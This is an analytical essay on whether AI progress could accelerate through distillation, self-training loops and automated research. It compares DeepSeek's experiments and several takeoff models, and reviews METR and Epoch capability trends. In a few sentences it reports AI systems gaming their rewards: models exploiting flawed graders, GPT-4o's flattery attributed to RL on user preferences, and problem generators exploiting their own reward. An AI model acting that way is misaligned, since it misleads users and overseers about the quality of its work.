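DeepSeek ran the clearest comparison between distillation and direct reinforcement learning. It used R1 to generate 800,000 training examples and trained several smaller open models on them, with no RL afterwards. It also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with more than 10,000 steps of RL, without using R1's outputs. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt, as reported in *DeepSeek-R1*.

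| Benchmark | 32B, direct RL | 32B, distilled from R1 | 7B, distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 55.5 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 92.8 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 49.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 37.6 | 65.9 |

The distilled 32B model beat direct RL on every test, and even the distilled 7B model beat it on the two mathematics tests. Distillation also took little compute. R1 averaged about 8,800 tokens on recent contest problems. At that length, generating 800,000 answers takes about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. That is less than a five-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain R1's base model, though the estimate leaves out any attempts that DeepSeek discarded.

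Running the 32B student saves less computation than its size suggests. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, while the student uses all 32 billion of its own. It therefore needs much less memory than R1 but only about 14% less arithmetic per token. The 7B student needs about a fifth as much arithmetic per token as R1.

These students also still reason at length. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that students trained this way can copy their teacher's unnecessary reasoning along with the useful part. DeepSeek's experiment therefore shows that a smaller model can learn to reason from a bigger one's traces, but not that a model can learn to do without the reasoning, which Ord's loop requires.

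DeepSeek came closer to testing that when it used R1's outputs to improve ordinary models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares two versions of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, one trained on short reasoning and the other on data distilled from R1. On LiveCodeBench, distillation raised the score from 31.1% to 37.4% and made answers only 9% longer. On MATH-500, it raised the score from 74.6% to 83.2% but nearly doubled the average answer's length, from 769 tokens to 1,510.

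We can roughly estimate g by assuming, as in the earlier illustration, that tenfold compute triples the odds of a correct answer. The improvement on MATH-500 is then equivalent to 3 times as much effective compute, and dividing by the increase in length gives a gain of about 1.5. On LiveCodeBench the gain is about 1.65. Both numbers depend heavily on the assumed curve, and the traces came from a stronger model, not from V2.5 itself. DeepSeek also didn't close the loop. It used R1's outputs to post-train DeepSeek-V3, but it built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the version before that post-training.

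Very small sets of traces can also have a large effect. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write reasoning traces for 59,000 questions. They removed the questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then picked 1,000 that covered 50 subject areas and mostly had long traces. Training a 32B Qwen model on these traces took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50%.

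The researchers then made the student think for longer by blocking the end of its reasoning and adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. This second amplification raised the score by only two problems, to 17 of 30 (56.7%), against 18 for the Gemini teacher. Accuracy levelled off after about six interruptions, and blocking the end too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

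Training on all 59,000 traces was not much better than training on the selected 1,000, while training on a random 1,000 was much worse. Only 53.6% of the selected traces reached the correct answer. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) similarly reported that training on R1's answers to 920 old AIME problems improved the same 32B base model more than direct RL did.

A thousand examples, almost half of them wrong, can't teach a model much new mathematics. They more likely taught it to use what it had learned in pretraining, by checking its work and trying alternatives. That would explain why the share s looks so high in these experiments. It is also a reason to expect less from a second round, since the model would already have learned to reason this way.

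The student model also has to be capable enough to learn from the traces. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) reports that small models trained directly on long traces often copied the form of the reasoning without its logic. They repeated themselves and reconsidered so often that they never gave an answer.

### What happens over several rounds

The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes rStar-Math, which has a design close to AlphaGo Zero's. Researchers started with 747,000 maths problems and ran four rounds, each time searching for good solutions and then retraining. A 7B model reached 90.0% on the MATH benchmark.

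DeepSeek tried tree search for R1 but abandoned it. A language model has far more possible next steps than a Go player, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend from each point, and the model sometimes got stuck on poor solutions. The search also needed a second model to judge unfinished answers, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one good enough to keep improving from round to round.

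In simpler loops, the gains can stall or reverse. *Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied self-training on medical exam questions. The researchers had the model attempt each question ten times, then retrained the original base model on the correct solutions and 1,000 traces from R1. They found that existing self-training methods often fell short on complex reasoning tasks, and warned that repeated rounds could make a model worse.

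Zhong and colleagues traced the problem to the data. Most of the correct solutions were to easy questions, and even a 7B model left more than 500 of about 8,300 questions unsolved. Many correct solutions were also repetitive, and training on them made the model less accurate and more verbose. Choosing the shortest solutions reduced token use but also lowered accuracy.

The researchers partly remedied this by reusing failed attempts in which the model reached the right answer midway but went on to reach a wrong one. They cut these attempts off at the right answer and had the model respond from there. Combined with a filter against repetitive reasoning, this raised average performance by up to 10.9% and cut inference costs by up to 42.4%. Reusing failed attempts this way adds nothing for questions where the model never reaches the right answer.

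RL on a model's own attempts can fail faster. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7B Qwen model on competitive programming with REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm. The share of problems it solved in one attempt rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200, though the tasks and reward stayed the same. This was a single run, but the same rise and fall appeared in sequences of ten shorter runs with 3B and 7B models.

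At 7B parameters, those sequences ended with an average score of 11.8%. Stopping each run near its peak and continuing from the best version raised the final score to 22.2%. Switching to GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, gave 20.7%, but each run still lost about 17 points after its peak. DeepSeek trained the much larger R1-Zero with GRPO for 10,400 steps and it kept improving, so collapse is not inevitable.

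Loss of diversity is a common explanation for why the loop stops. Lin cites earlier work in which repeated training raised accuracy on the first attempt but made answers more alike and weakened performance on unfamiliar tasks. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in a set per attempt, so 64 attempts solve practically all of them. After training, it solves 60% of the problems every time and the other 40% never. Its single-attempt score has tripled, but 64 attempts now solve no more problems than one does. In the formula, a has fallen to 1, and extra attempts no longer produce new solutions for the next round of training.

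Selection alone can narrow the range of answers a model gives. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) studies models that train on their own most common answers, with no outside check. That range shrinks with each round, and when the majority answer is wrong, correct alternatives become harder to recover. Rewarding answers that differ from the others reduced the damage.

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) splits a fixed amount of data and compute across several small models that train on their collective output. Using one or two models worked best at first, but their performance deteriorated quickly, and using four worked best over ten rounds. In a 20-round test, the best number of models kept rising. The experiment measured how well the models predicted text, which is only indirectly related to reasoning.

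Practice problems that a model writes for itself can also lose variety. *R-Diverse* (2026) traces collapse in such systems to a "Diversity Illusion", in which problems look varied but exercise the same few skills. It reports sustained improvement after penalising repeats of earlier problems and comparing problems by the skills they need. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research that attributes plateaus to problem generators learning to exploit their own reward. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which moving from easy to hard problems over successive rounds improves results.

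Most of these experiments used models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the leading companies probably use better, unpublished methods. Still, the results fit a shrinking gain better than a constant one, and none shows a gain that grows from round to round. New problems or a better base model may restore the gain for a while. If each new base model allows the same limited improvement, such as the factor of 4.8 in the table, the loop improves every generation but doesn't speed up progress from one generation to the next.

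### Scarce problems and the limits of the teacher

Sceptics doubt that developers can supply enough problems. The small trace sets seem to support them. If a thousand examples give most of the benefit, reasoning training may be a one-time improvement that more of the same data can't extend. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) reports that Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one RL stage for its Qwen models. Each pair had to be new to the model and as hard as the model could handle, and the full set had to cover many subjects. Finding them took extensive filtering and many test runs. AI companies also pay people with doctorates to write questions.

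Patel and AJ are nevertheless optimistic. When a question has no definite answer, a second model can grade responses against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer contains. More than 260 physicians helped OpenAI write rubrics for medical questions. Reasoning models are also better graders than ordinary models, so progress in one round could make selection more accurate in the next. This is the most plausible way for g to rise. But a model may also learn to produce whatever a flawed grader rewards, and Patel and AJ partly attribute GPT-4o's excessive flattery to RL on users' preferences.

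At least one laboratory reportedly generates training data on inference chips that would otherwise sit idle when customer demand is low. This makes extra rounds cheaper, but they still need a reliable check on the answers, which more chips can't provide.

A second objection is that distilled models at best match their teachers. All of DeepSeek's distilled models scored below R1, and the s1 model fell just short of Gemini. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

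In the loop, the teacher is the model's previous version with more time to think, so the student can fall short of its teacher and still be a better starting point for the next round, as AlphaGo Zero's network was. Selecting correct answers also makes the training data better than the teacher's typical answer. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems on an average attempt but 90% at least once in 64 attempts, so a developer with a reliable checker could collect correct solutions to problems that R1 usually gets wrong. DeepSeek also expected RL after distillation to improve its students substantially.

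### Catching up with a leader and moving the frontier

Nearly all of the large gains came from a weaker model learning from a stronger one. A company that is behind can use distillation to catch up, but the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

Suppose a leader's effective compute is 100 times a follower's, and each round of distillation closes 80% of the remaining gap on a logarithmic scale. The first round multiplies the follower's effective compute by 40, leaving a gap of 2.5x. With the same teacher, the second round multiplies it by 2.1 and the third by 1.2. The follower's gain per round keeps shrinking towards 1x unless the leader improves. A modeller who assumed that the leader also gains 40x per round would wrongly forecast an explosion, because the 40x gain comes from the follower catching up.

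Estimates of software progress can contain the same error. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's figure of 16x to 60x a year measures catch-up progress, or how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Some of the later models probably trained on the outputs of earlier, stronger ones. Their efficiency gains are real, but a leading developer can't expect the same rate when it tries to reach a capability for the first time.

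A leader can still distil its own largest model into a smaller one. This lowers prices and lets it run more copies, which helps if those copies do research. It advances the frontier directly only if the student beats the teacher when both have the same long thinking budget. DeepSeek's 32B student did not beat its teacher, R1, in this way. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the student's AIME score from 72.6% to 83.3%, which is above R1's score for a single attempt but below the 86.7% that R1 reached with majority voting.

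Evidence from the leading companies is indirect. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3, which would be one round of the loop. Later OpenAI models reached similar scores with far fewer tokens, which is consistent with repeated distillation, but better RL or a stronger base model could have the same effect. A company could separate these explanations by keeping the base model and the problems fixed for five or more rounds and measuring each version at a short and a long thinking budget.

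## How current takeoff models represent the new inputs

Longer thinking and more RL can make AI researchers better, and both use chips. Most takeoff models can represent the improvement as an increase in effective compute, but few account for the chips used. Of six models published since the start of 2025, none has a separate input for RL compute. Two have one for inference compute, and only one of those lets a developer trade extra thinking on a task for training.

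### Where each model puts RL and thinking

In *GATE*, a planner divides compute between training and inference. The two amounts determine the share of tasks AI can do and how much labour it supplies on each. Extra inference compute on a task can substitute for some training compute, up to a cap. The model has no separate term for RL. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and leaves out the availability and quality of data, which would include the supply of RL tasks.

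The August 2025 model that Davidson and Houlden built for Forethought counts inference-time techniques "like o1" as software, along with algorithms, data, fine-tuning and scaffolding (the programs that organise a model's work). They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute. Once AI has taken over research, they hold compute constant and let only software improve. The model therefore assumes that gains from longer thinking can continue without more chips.

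In this model, software initially doubles every three months, which is 16x a year. If effective compute grew tenfold a year and software contributed half of that growth in orders of magnitude, software would improve only 3.2x a year. "Software" here therefore seems to cover more than the training efficiency labeled S in older models.

The AI Futures Project published its model in December 2025 and revised it in August 2026. The model uses effective compute as its only measure of capability and assigns fixed shares of a company's chips to training, experiments and automated coding. Effective compute determines which coding tasks AI can do. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how much experimental work the company does. Research effort is that amount multiplied by research taste, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes as skill at setting research directions, selecting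 experiments and learning from them. Research effort then raises software efficiency.

This model counts RL compute as part of training and treats better reasoning as an increase in software efficiency. It represents the compute used for thinking only indirectly, by assuming that once AI can do a task, its output per unit of compute rises as a fixed power of effective compute. Suppose a new AI system is more capable but needs ten times as many tokens for the same work. Because its effective compute is higher, the equation gives it more output per unit of compute, when in reality it would produce less.

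METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) replaces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters with eight. It uses one series for compute and one for software efficiency because it assumes that training and running AI become more efficient at the same rate. In the model, people do the tasks that AI can't, and AI does the rest so fast that nobody waits for it. The amount of thinking an AI worker needs therefore doesn't affect the forecast. METR does mention RL and inference as dimensions that developers have already scaled up after pretraining, and suggests that one or two more could keep progress going.

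Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate more of the inputs, with different quantities for training compute, experiment compute, data and the inference compute that runs AI researchers. They treat RL as part of training. They note that scaling laws for RL are largely unpublished, and they ask companies to release figures on post-training compute.

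*Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), a paper on verifying restraint in AI development, divides a laboratory's compute among capability research, safety and inference, which here means serving customers. At full speed, half of the compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to serving customers.

| Model | RL compute | Thinking per task | Compute that runs AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
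| *GATE* | Part of training | Converts into training compute, up to a cap | No separate research workforce |
| Forethought | Total compute fixed, RL methods count as software | Counts as software | AI labour grows in proportion to software |
| AI Futures Model | Part of training | Part of effective compute | A fixed share of chips, for coding only |
| METR | Part of one compute series | No effect | Never a constraint |
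| Cunningham and colleagues | Part of training | No separate term | Separate input |
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | No separate term | No separate term | No separate term |

### When progress accelerates

Several of these models use the same equation for software progress:

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, R is research effort, and β, as in Ord's version, measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. S^β grows in proportion to accumulated research effort, so raising software efficiency by one order of magnitude takes β orders of magnitude more accumulated research effort.

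If AI does the research, raising software efficiency (S) also raises research effort (R). R is proportional to S^m if each tenfold increase in S multiplies R by 10^m. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(m−β), and each tenfold increase in S takes 10^(β−m) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if m is greater than β and slows down if m is smaller.

As an illustration, let β be 0.5 and let the first OOM take a year.

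| OOM of software efficiency | Months if m = 0.7 | Months if m = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 7.6 | 19 |
| 3rd | 4.8 | 30 |
| 4th | 3.0 | 48 |
| Total | 27 | 109 |

With m at 0.7, all later OOMs together would take only about five more months, though in reality software would approach some limit before then. With m at 0.3, each OOM takes 1.6 times as long as the last, and the developer would need more chips to keep up the pace.

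Forethought writes the condition as r > 1. In its model, AI labour is proportional to S, and research effort rises with labour to the power λα. Here λ again allows for duplicated effort, and α is the weight of labour relative to experiment compute. So m equals λα, and

r = λα/β = m/β

The two cases in the table have r values of 1.4 and 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues state the condition using elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If S rises by 1%, the rate of discovery changes by (1 − β)% directly and by m% through better AI researchers. Growth accelerates when 1 − β + m exceeds 1, which again means m exceeds β.

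The models differ on where m comes from. In Forethought's model, more efficient software mainly supplies more labour. The AI Futures Project expects coding labour to matter less and less once experiment compute is scarce, so the fastest takeoffs in its model depend on research taste. In a "taste-only singularity", better taste makes each doubling of capability faster than the last, without more chips or better coding.

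Crossing the threshold matters less over a single year than the term "singularity" suggests. Forethought's median r is 1.2, and its formula has a λα of about 0.3. At its median initial speed-up of eightfold, software would double in 11 days. Without limits on software, a millionfold improvement would take about five and a half months, or about 13 months if r were 0.8 and progress were slowing down. In both cases, the time depends mostly on the initial speed-up, which depends on how many AI researchers the developer can run.

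### Where the costs of RL and thinking would enter

RL scaling can make estimates of β too low. Modellers estimate β by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research. Suppose they attribute to software all progress that pretraining compute doesn't explain, but 30% of that progress, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), came from using more RL compute. Software efficiency then grew by only 0.7 OOMs for every OOM they counted, so an estimated β of 0.5 should be 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

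Using more tokens to think reduces m. If each order of magnitude (OOM) of progress also makes AI researchers use about three times as many tokens (half an OOM), the same chips can run only about a third as many researchers. Forethought's exponent on the number of workers is 0.3, so research effort loses 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 OOMs, and m falls from 0.7 to 0.55.

| Costs included | β | m | Time for each OOM, relative to the one before |
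|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 30% of past gains came from RL compute | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.03 |
| Thinking triples with each OOM | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.55 | 1.46 |

These numbers are invented, but moderate corrections like these can turn an accelerating forecast into a slowing one. Corrections could also favor acceleration. Newer models often need fewer tokens for the same task, which would raise m, as would RL that trains research taste directly.

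### Measuring research taste

When the AI Futures Project built its model, little data linked research taste to algorithmic progress, so it relied on a small survey of researchers and on how fast AI had passed through the human range in other fields. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured part of research taste directly. They gave 20 models eight research problems, such as curating pretraining data or fine-tuning a model. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed second model wrote the code and ran it on a single H100. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions.

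The score is a compute multiplier, so a model that matches the best expert's result in half the chip time scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3. Since GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points, compared with every 15.7 before.

If we treat the multiplier as research taste, we can roughly estimate m. At 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in effective compute, each doubling adds 4.5 points, so m is 4.5/4.6, or about 1. At 9.2 points per tenfold increase, derived from Meta's Llama models, m is 0.6. The older trend gives an m of 0.3 under the first conversion and 0.2 under the second. METR puts β between 0.3 and 1, so the recent trend implies acceleration for almost all of that range under the first conversion, but only about half of it under the second.

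When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own estimate into the AI Futures Model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. Their problems have quick, clear scores, and the models did not have to choose which problems were worth solving. When they withheld the scoring rule on four of the problems, two models' multipliers fell by half or slightly more, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

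The experiment also leaves out the cost of thinking, because each run was limited to 40 H100-hours but the model could write tokens without limit while planning. When Claude Opus 4.8 planned the experiments, tokens for all the agents involved cost about $190 a run, while the 40 H100-hours cost $100 at the price the researchers used. Experiments at a leading laboratory use far more chips, so thinking would probably be a smaller share of the total cost there.

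More thinking seemed to help Opus 5.0, whose multiplier rose with its reasoning effort. In one version, the researchers made it keep thinking until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began to predict results and list reasons for stopping an experiment early. Its multiplier was 38% higher than at the normal maximum setting, for 53% more total cost, though the uncertainty range includes zero improvement. If longer thinking also explains part of newer models' higher multipliers, the estimate of m includes that benefit but not its cost.

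### A feedback condition with an inference term

Cunningham and colleagues come closest to putting that cost into the feedback condition. They break the loop into three factors, and progress sustains its own acceleration if their product exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of software efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They put both growth rates at about 3x a year, so the return is 1. For the last factor, they use 6.5 ECI points for each e-fold increase in efficiency, or 15 for each tenfold increase. Research effort would therefore have to rise by about 15% (1/6.5) with each additional ECI point.

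For comparison, Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16-point rise in ECI since early 2025, which gives a productivity gain of about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so on these numbers the loop is not yet strong enough, although they think it is getting stronger.

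Their result depends on how much of the recent progress counts as software. The figure of 3x a year covers only pretraining, unlike Epoch AI's best guess of 10x. The next table combines these two rates with the two conversions from effective compute to ECI.

| Software growth per year | ECI points per tenfold increase | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 15 | 15% |
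| 3x | 9.2 | 25% |
| 10x | 15 | 7% |
| 10x | 9.2 | 12% |

The reported 9% is enough in only one of the four cases. Even that case is doubtful because research effort has probably grown faster than 3x a year recently. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in research effort lowers the return to research and raises the threshold.

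Inference compute enters through the middle factor. If K is the inference compute spent on research and C is capability (e raised to the power of the ECI), the effective number of AI researchers is

N = K × C^γ

Cunningham and colleagues take a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 from Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 work on trading training compute for inference compute. With these values, one more ECI point is equivalent to 16% to 35% more AI workers. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, it is equivalent to 10 to 90 times more inference compute.

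This is the same exchange rate k, here about 1 to 2, and it also holds only for tasks the weaker system can do. The estimate predates reasoning models, and Cunningham and colleagues call it out of date.

If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the gain in research effort per ECI point equals γ multiplied by the share of that budget it spends on running AI researchers. A 15% gain per point would require half of the research budget if γ is 0.3, and all of it if γ is 0.15. No company has published its share. Directly measuring how much research output rises with each new model would make γ unnecessary, but studies of AI's effect on productivity seldom report the change in capability.

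The same paper contains an equation that could give RL its own place. If a system needs two processes whose compute costs add up, its overall efficiency A follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose pretraining and RL each take half of a developer's training compute, and AI researchers make RL 100 times more efficient but cannot improve pretraining. The total compute required then falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt because progress speeds up and then stalls, limited by the part that AI has not improved, which a single value of S cannot capture. They expect larger gains where results are easy to check.

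### Counting software gains only after retraining

The AI Futures Model originally multiplied training compute by the latest software efficiency at every moment, so a better algorithm improved the company's AI researchers as soon as anyone discovered it. Since August 2026, the model has simulated the leading AI's training run, and a discovery raises capability only after the company has used it to train an AI.

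This matters most when progress is fastest. In the accelerating example above, the fifth, sixth and seventh OOMs take 1.9, 1.2 and 0.8 months. If a training run takes three months, the AI researchers during the run are all copies of the previous model. They can keep finding better algorithms, but their research ability does not improve until the new model is ready. The time between models then limits how quickly the feedback builds, however large m is.

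A company can shorten its training runs by giving up some of the gain in effective compute. If its algorithms become ten times as efficient, another three-month run will have ten times the effective compute of the last one, and a one-month run will have about three times as much. Forethought tested a version of its model in which faster progress uses up some of the software gains in this way. Its main conclusion still held that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been recently, and possibly more than ten times.

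The AI Futures Project likewise reports a somewhat slower takeoff, with very fast takeoffs less likely. The change also lets it estimate the effect of policies that reduce training compute.

Reasoning models complicate the rule in both directions. A longer thinking budget or a better program for coordinating agents can help an existing model immediately, without retraining. A new RL method needs training but may not need a new pretrained model. But RL on long research tasks can take months. A takeoff model that separated RL from pretraining could give each its own training time and let inference improvements take effect immediately.

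### Dividing a fixed stock of chips

A company that found inference-time reasoning more useful would presumably give it more chips. *GATE* can represent this response because its planner divides compute between training and inference to get the best long-run outcome. In the AI Futures Model, the shares of compute for training, experiments and automated coding do not depend on how useful each one is.

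One of its modellers gave several reasons for this. The team had limited time and expected the choice to affect results less than other parts of the model. It was also unclear what the company should maximise. If the goal were to have the best model at the end of the year, the company should spend all its compute on experiments first and then switch entirely to training, so the answer would depend on an arbitrary deadline. Optimising the division of compute could also make the equations harder to solve.

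The modeller suggested testing how much it matters that the model splits chips between automated coding and experiments in fixed shares. The test is to calculate how many extra chips for experiments would keep research effort the same if automated coding lost one chip. With the best division, the answer is always one, but the modeller expected the model to give a different number. Fixed shares could make takeoff look slower than it would be, since a company that can move its chips can always do at least as well. The error would probably be largest after a change such as the arrival of reasoning models, when the best division shifts quickly.

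### Why existing data can't settle r

Forethought puts r between 0.4 and 3.6 and gives a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial speed-up. Better statistics on past research may not narrow this range much. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models from the number of papers in each field. Their central estimates were above 1, but all were very uncertain, and the overall range included values below 1.

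They then explained why they did not trust these estimates. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from others. Language models, for instance, use residual connections, which were developed largely through work on computer vision. Academic research is also left out when only the staff and chips of AI companies are counted. For software progress, researchers have only an average growth rate and have to assume that the rate was constant, although reasoning models may have increased it.

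A second estimate used OpenAI's staff, which grew about 2.3x a year, and its compute spending, which grew about 3.7x a year. With a weight of two-thirds on compute and one-third on labour, research inputs grew about 3.2x a year. r is the logarithm of software growth divided by the logarithm of input growth. If AI labour grows while experiment compute stays fixed, only labour's one-third weight contributes, so r falls to a third of its value.

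| Software growth per year | r before allowing for scarce experiment compute | r with experiment compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 3x (the Epoch AI researchers' figure) | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10x (including post-training) | 2.0 | 0.67 |

A forecaster at the AI Futures Project made a similar calculation for OpenAI with the 10x figure and got an r between 1.8 and 2.8. The two sides agree closely on how fast OpenAI's inputs grew but differ over whether software improves 3x or 10x a year, partly because they disagree about how much credit post-training, including reasoning, should get. The forecaster did not take the high r as proof of an explosion either, because the calculation treats all research labour alike. The supply of chips for experiments soon limits the value of extra coding labour, while better research taste makes each experiment more useful.

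Both calculations also extrapolate far beyond the conditions in their data. In the years they cover, staff and compute grew a few-fold each year, and people did nearly all the research. After automation, AI labour might grow by orders of magnitude while experiment compute barely changed. No historical period resembles that, and even perfect records of past staff and spending would not be enough to work out how well labour can replace experiments.

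The Epoch AI researchers therefore want experiments. A laboratory could give teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. It could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, or measure how much of software progress comes from better data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both labour and compute, and using AI agents as the labour because they cost less than people. A company could also ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

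Reasoning models also make it possible to test whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiment compute, at least on small problems. A laboratory could give the same AI researchers different amounts of each, then measure how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. Jaffe and Sherburn varied only the amount of thinking.

Only a few companies could run experiments at the scale of a leading model, because testing an algorithm at that scale takes as much compute as training the model. A critic of the proposal doubted that it would add much to existing machine-learning research, and preferred to study what still prevents AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data and its difficulty learning on the job.

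## Capability growth rates since 2024

Every takeoff model starts from an estimate of how fast AI is improving now, and that estimate has risen since reasoning models appeared. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every three to four months in the later part of that period. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before spring 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Forecasters disagree about whether the faster growth will last, and extrapolating the wrong rate can put a forecast off by years.

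### METR's time horizons

METR gives each AI agent a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and lets it attempt each one six times. It also pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, which is to fit an S-shaped curve to each agent's results. In symbols, the curve is

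p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and s determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half. METR then plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates, and the slope of the best-fit line gives the doubling time.

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again.

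| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

For models released since 2023, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, or about four months, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Its new figure for models released since 2024 is closer to three months, but that figure is based on few models and has no published confidence interval.

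Part of the change came from the new tasks. On the new suite, the time-horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the trend between them is steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks that should take eight hours or more, so the times for the other 26 are estimates.

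Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans seem to affect its time horizons more than the horizons' growth rate. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain times. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

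Equal proportional increases in human time may also not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's straight-line assumption with a flexible curve and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent speed-up in those years may come from the time scale. But growth stayed fast above 30 minutes. On METR's new tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, doubling every 113 days.

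METR's tasks have since become too easy to measure the best models. Estimating a model's time horizon requires tasks it fails as well as tasks it solves, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI. Results also became more sensitive to the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent estimates by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

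Poleg puts METR's fitted doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days with models up to April 2026 included, almost the same as in January. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the original series gives little information about growth since then. METR returned to the problem in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that progress is also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

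### The break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

To test for a change of pace in the ECI, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It fitted one straight line to them, and then a line with a single bend:

ECI = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Epoch modelled the index as growing at one constant rate before a break date and another after it. It tried 5,000 break dates and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The fitted growth rate was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

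A line with a bend always fits at least as well as one without, so Epoch compared the two with statistics that penalise extra parameters. The Akaike information criterion favoured the bent line by 13.5 to 1, and a stricter statistic favoured it by 5.7 to 1. When Epoch resampled the data, the 90% range for growth was 6 to 11 points a year before the bend and 13 to 18 after it. This is good evidence that growth sped up, but with only 17 records the size of the increase is uncertain, at between 1.3 and 3.1 times. The same method found a 40% acceleration in METR's series in October 2024.

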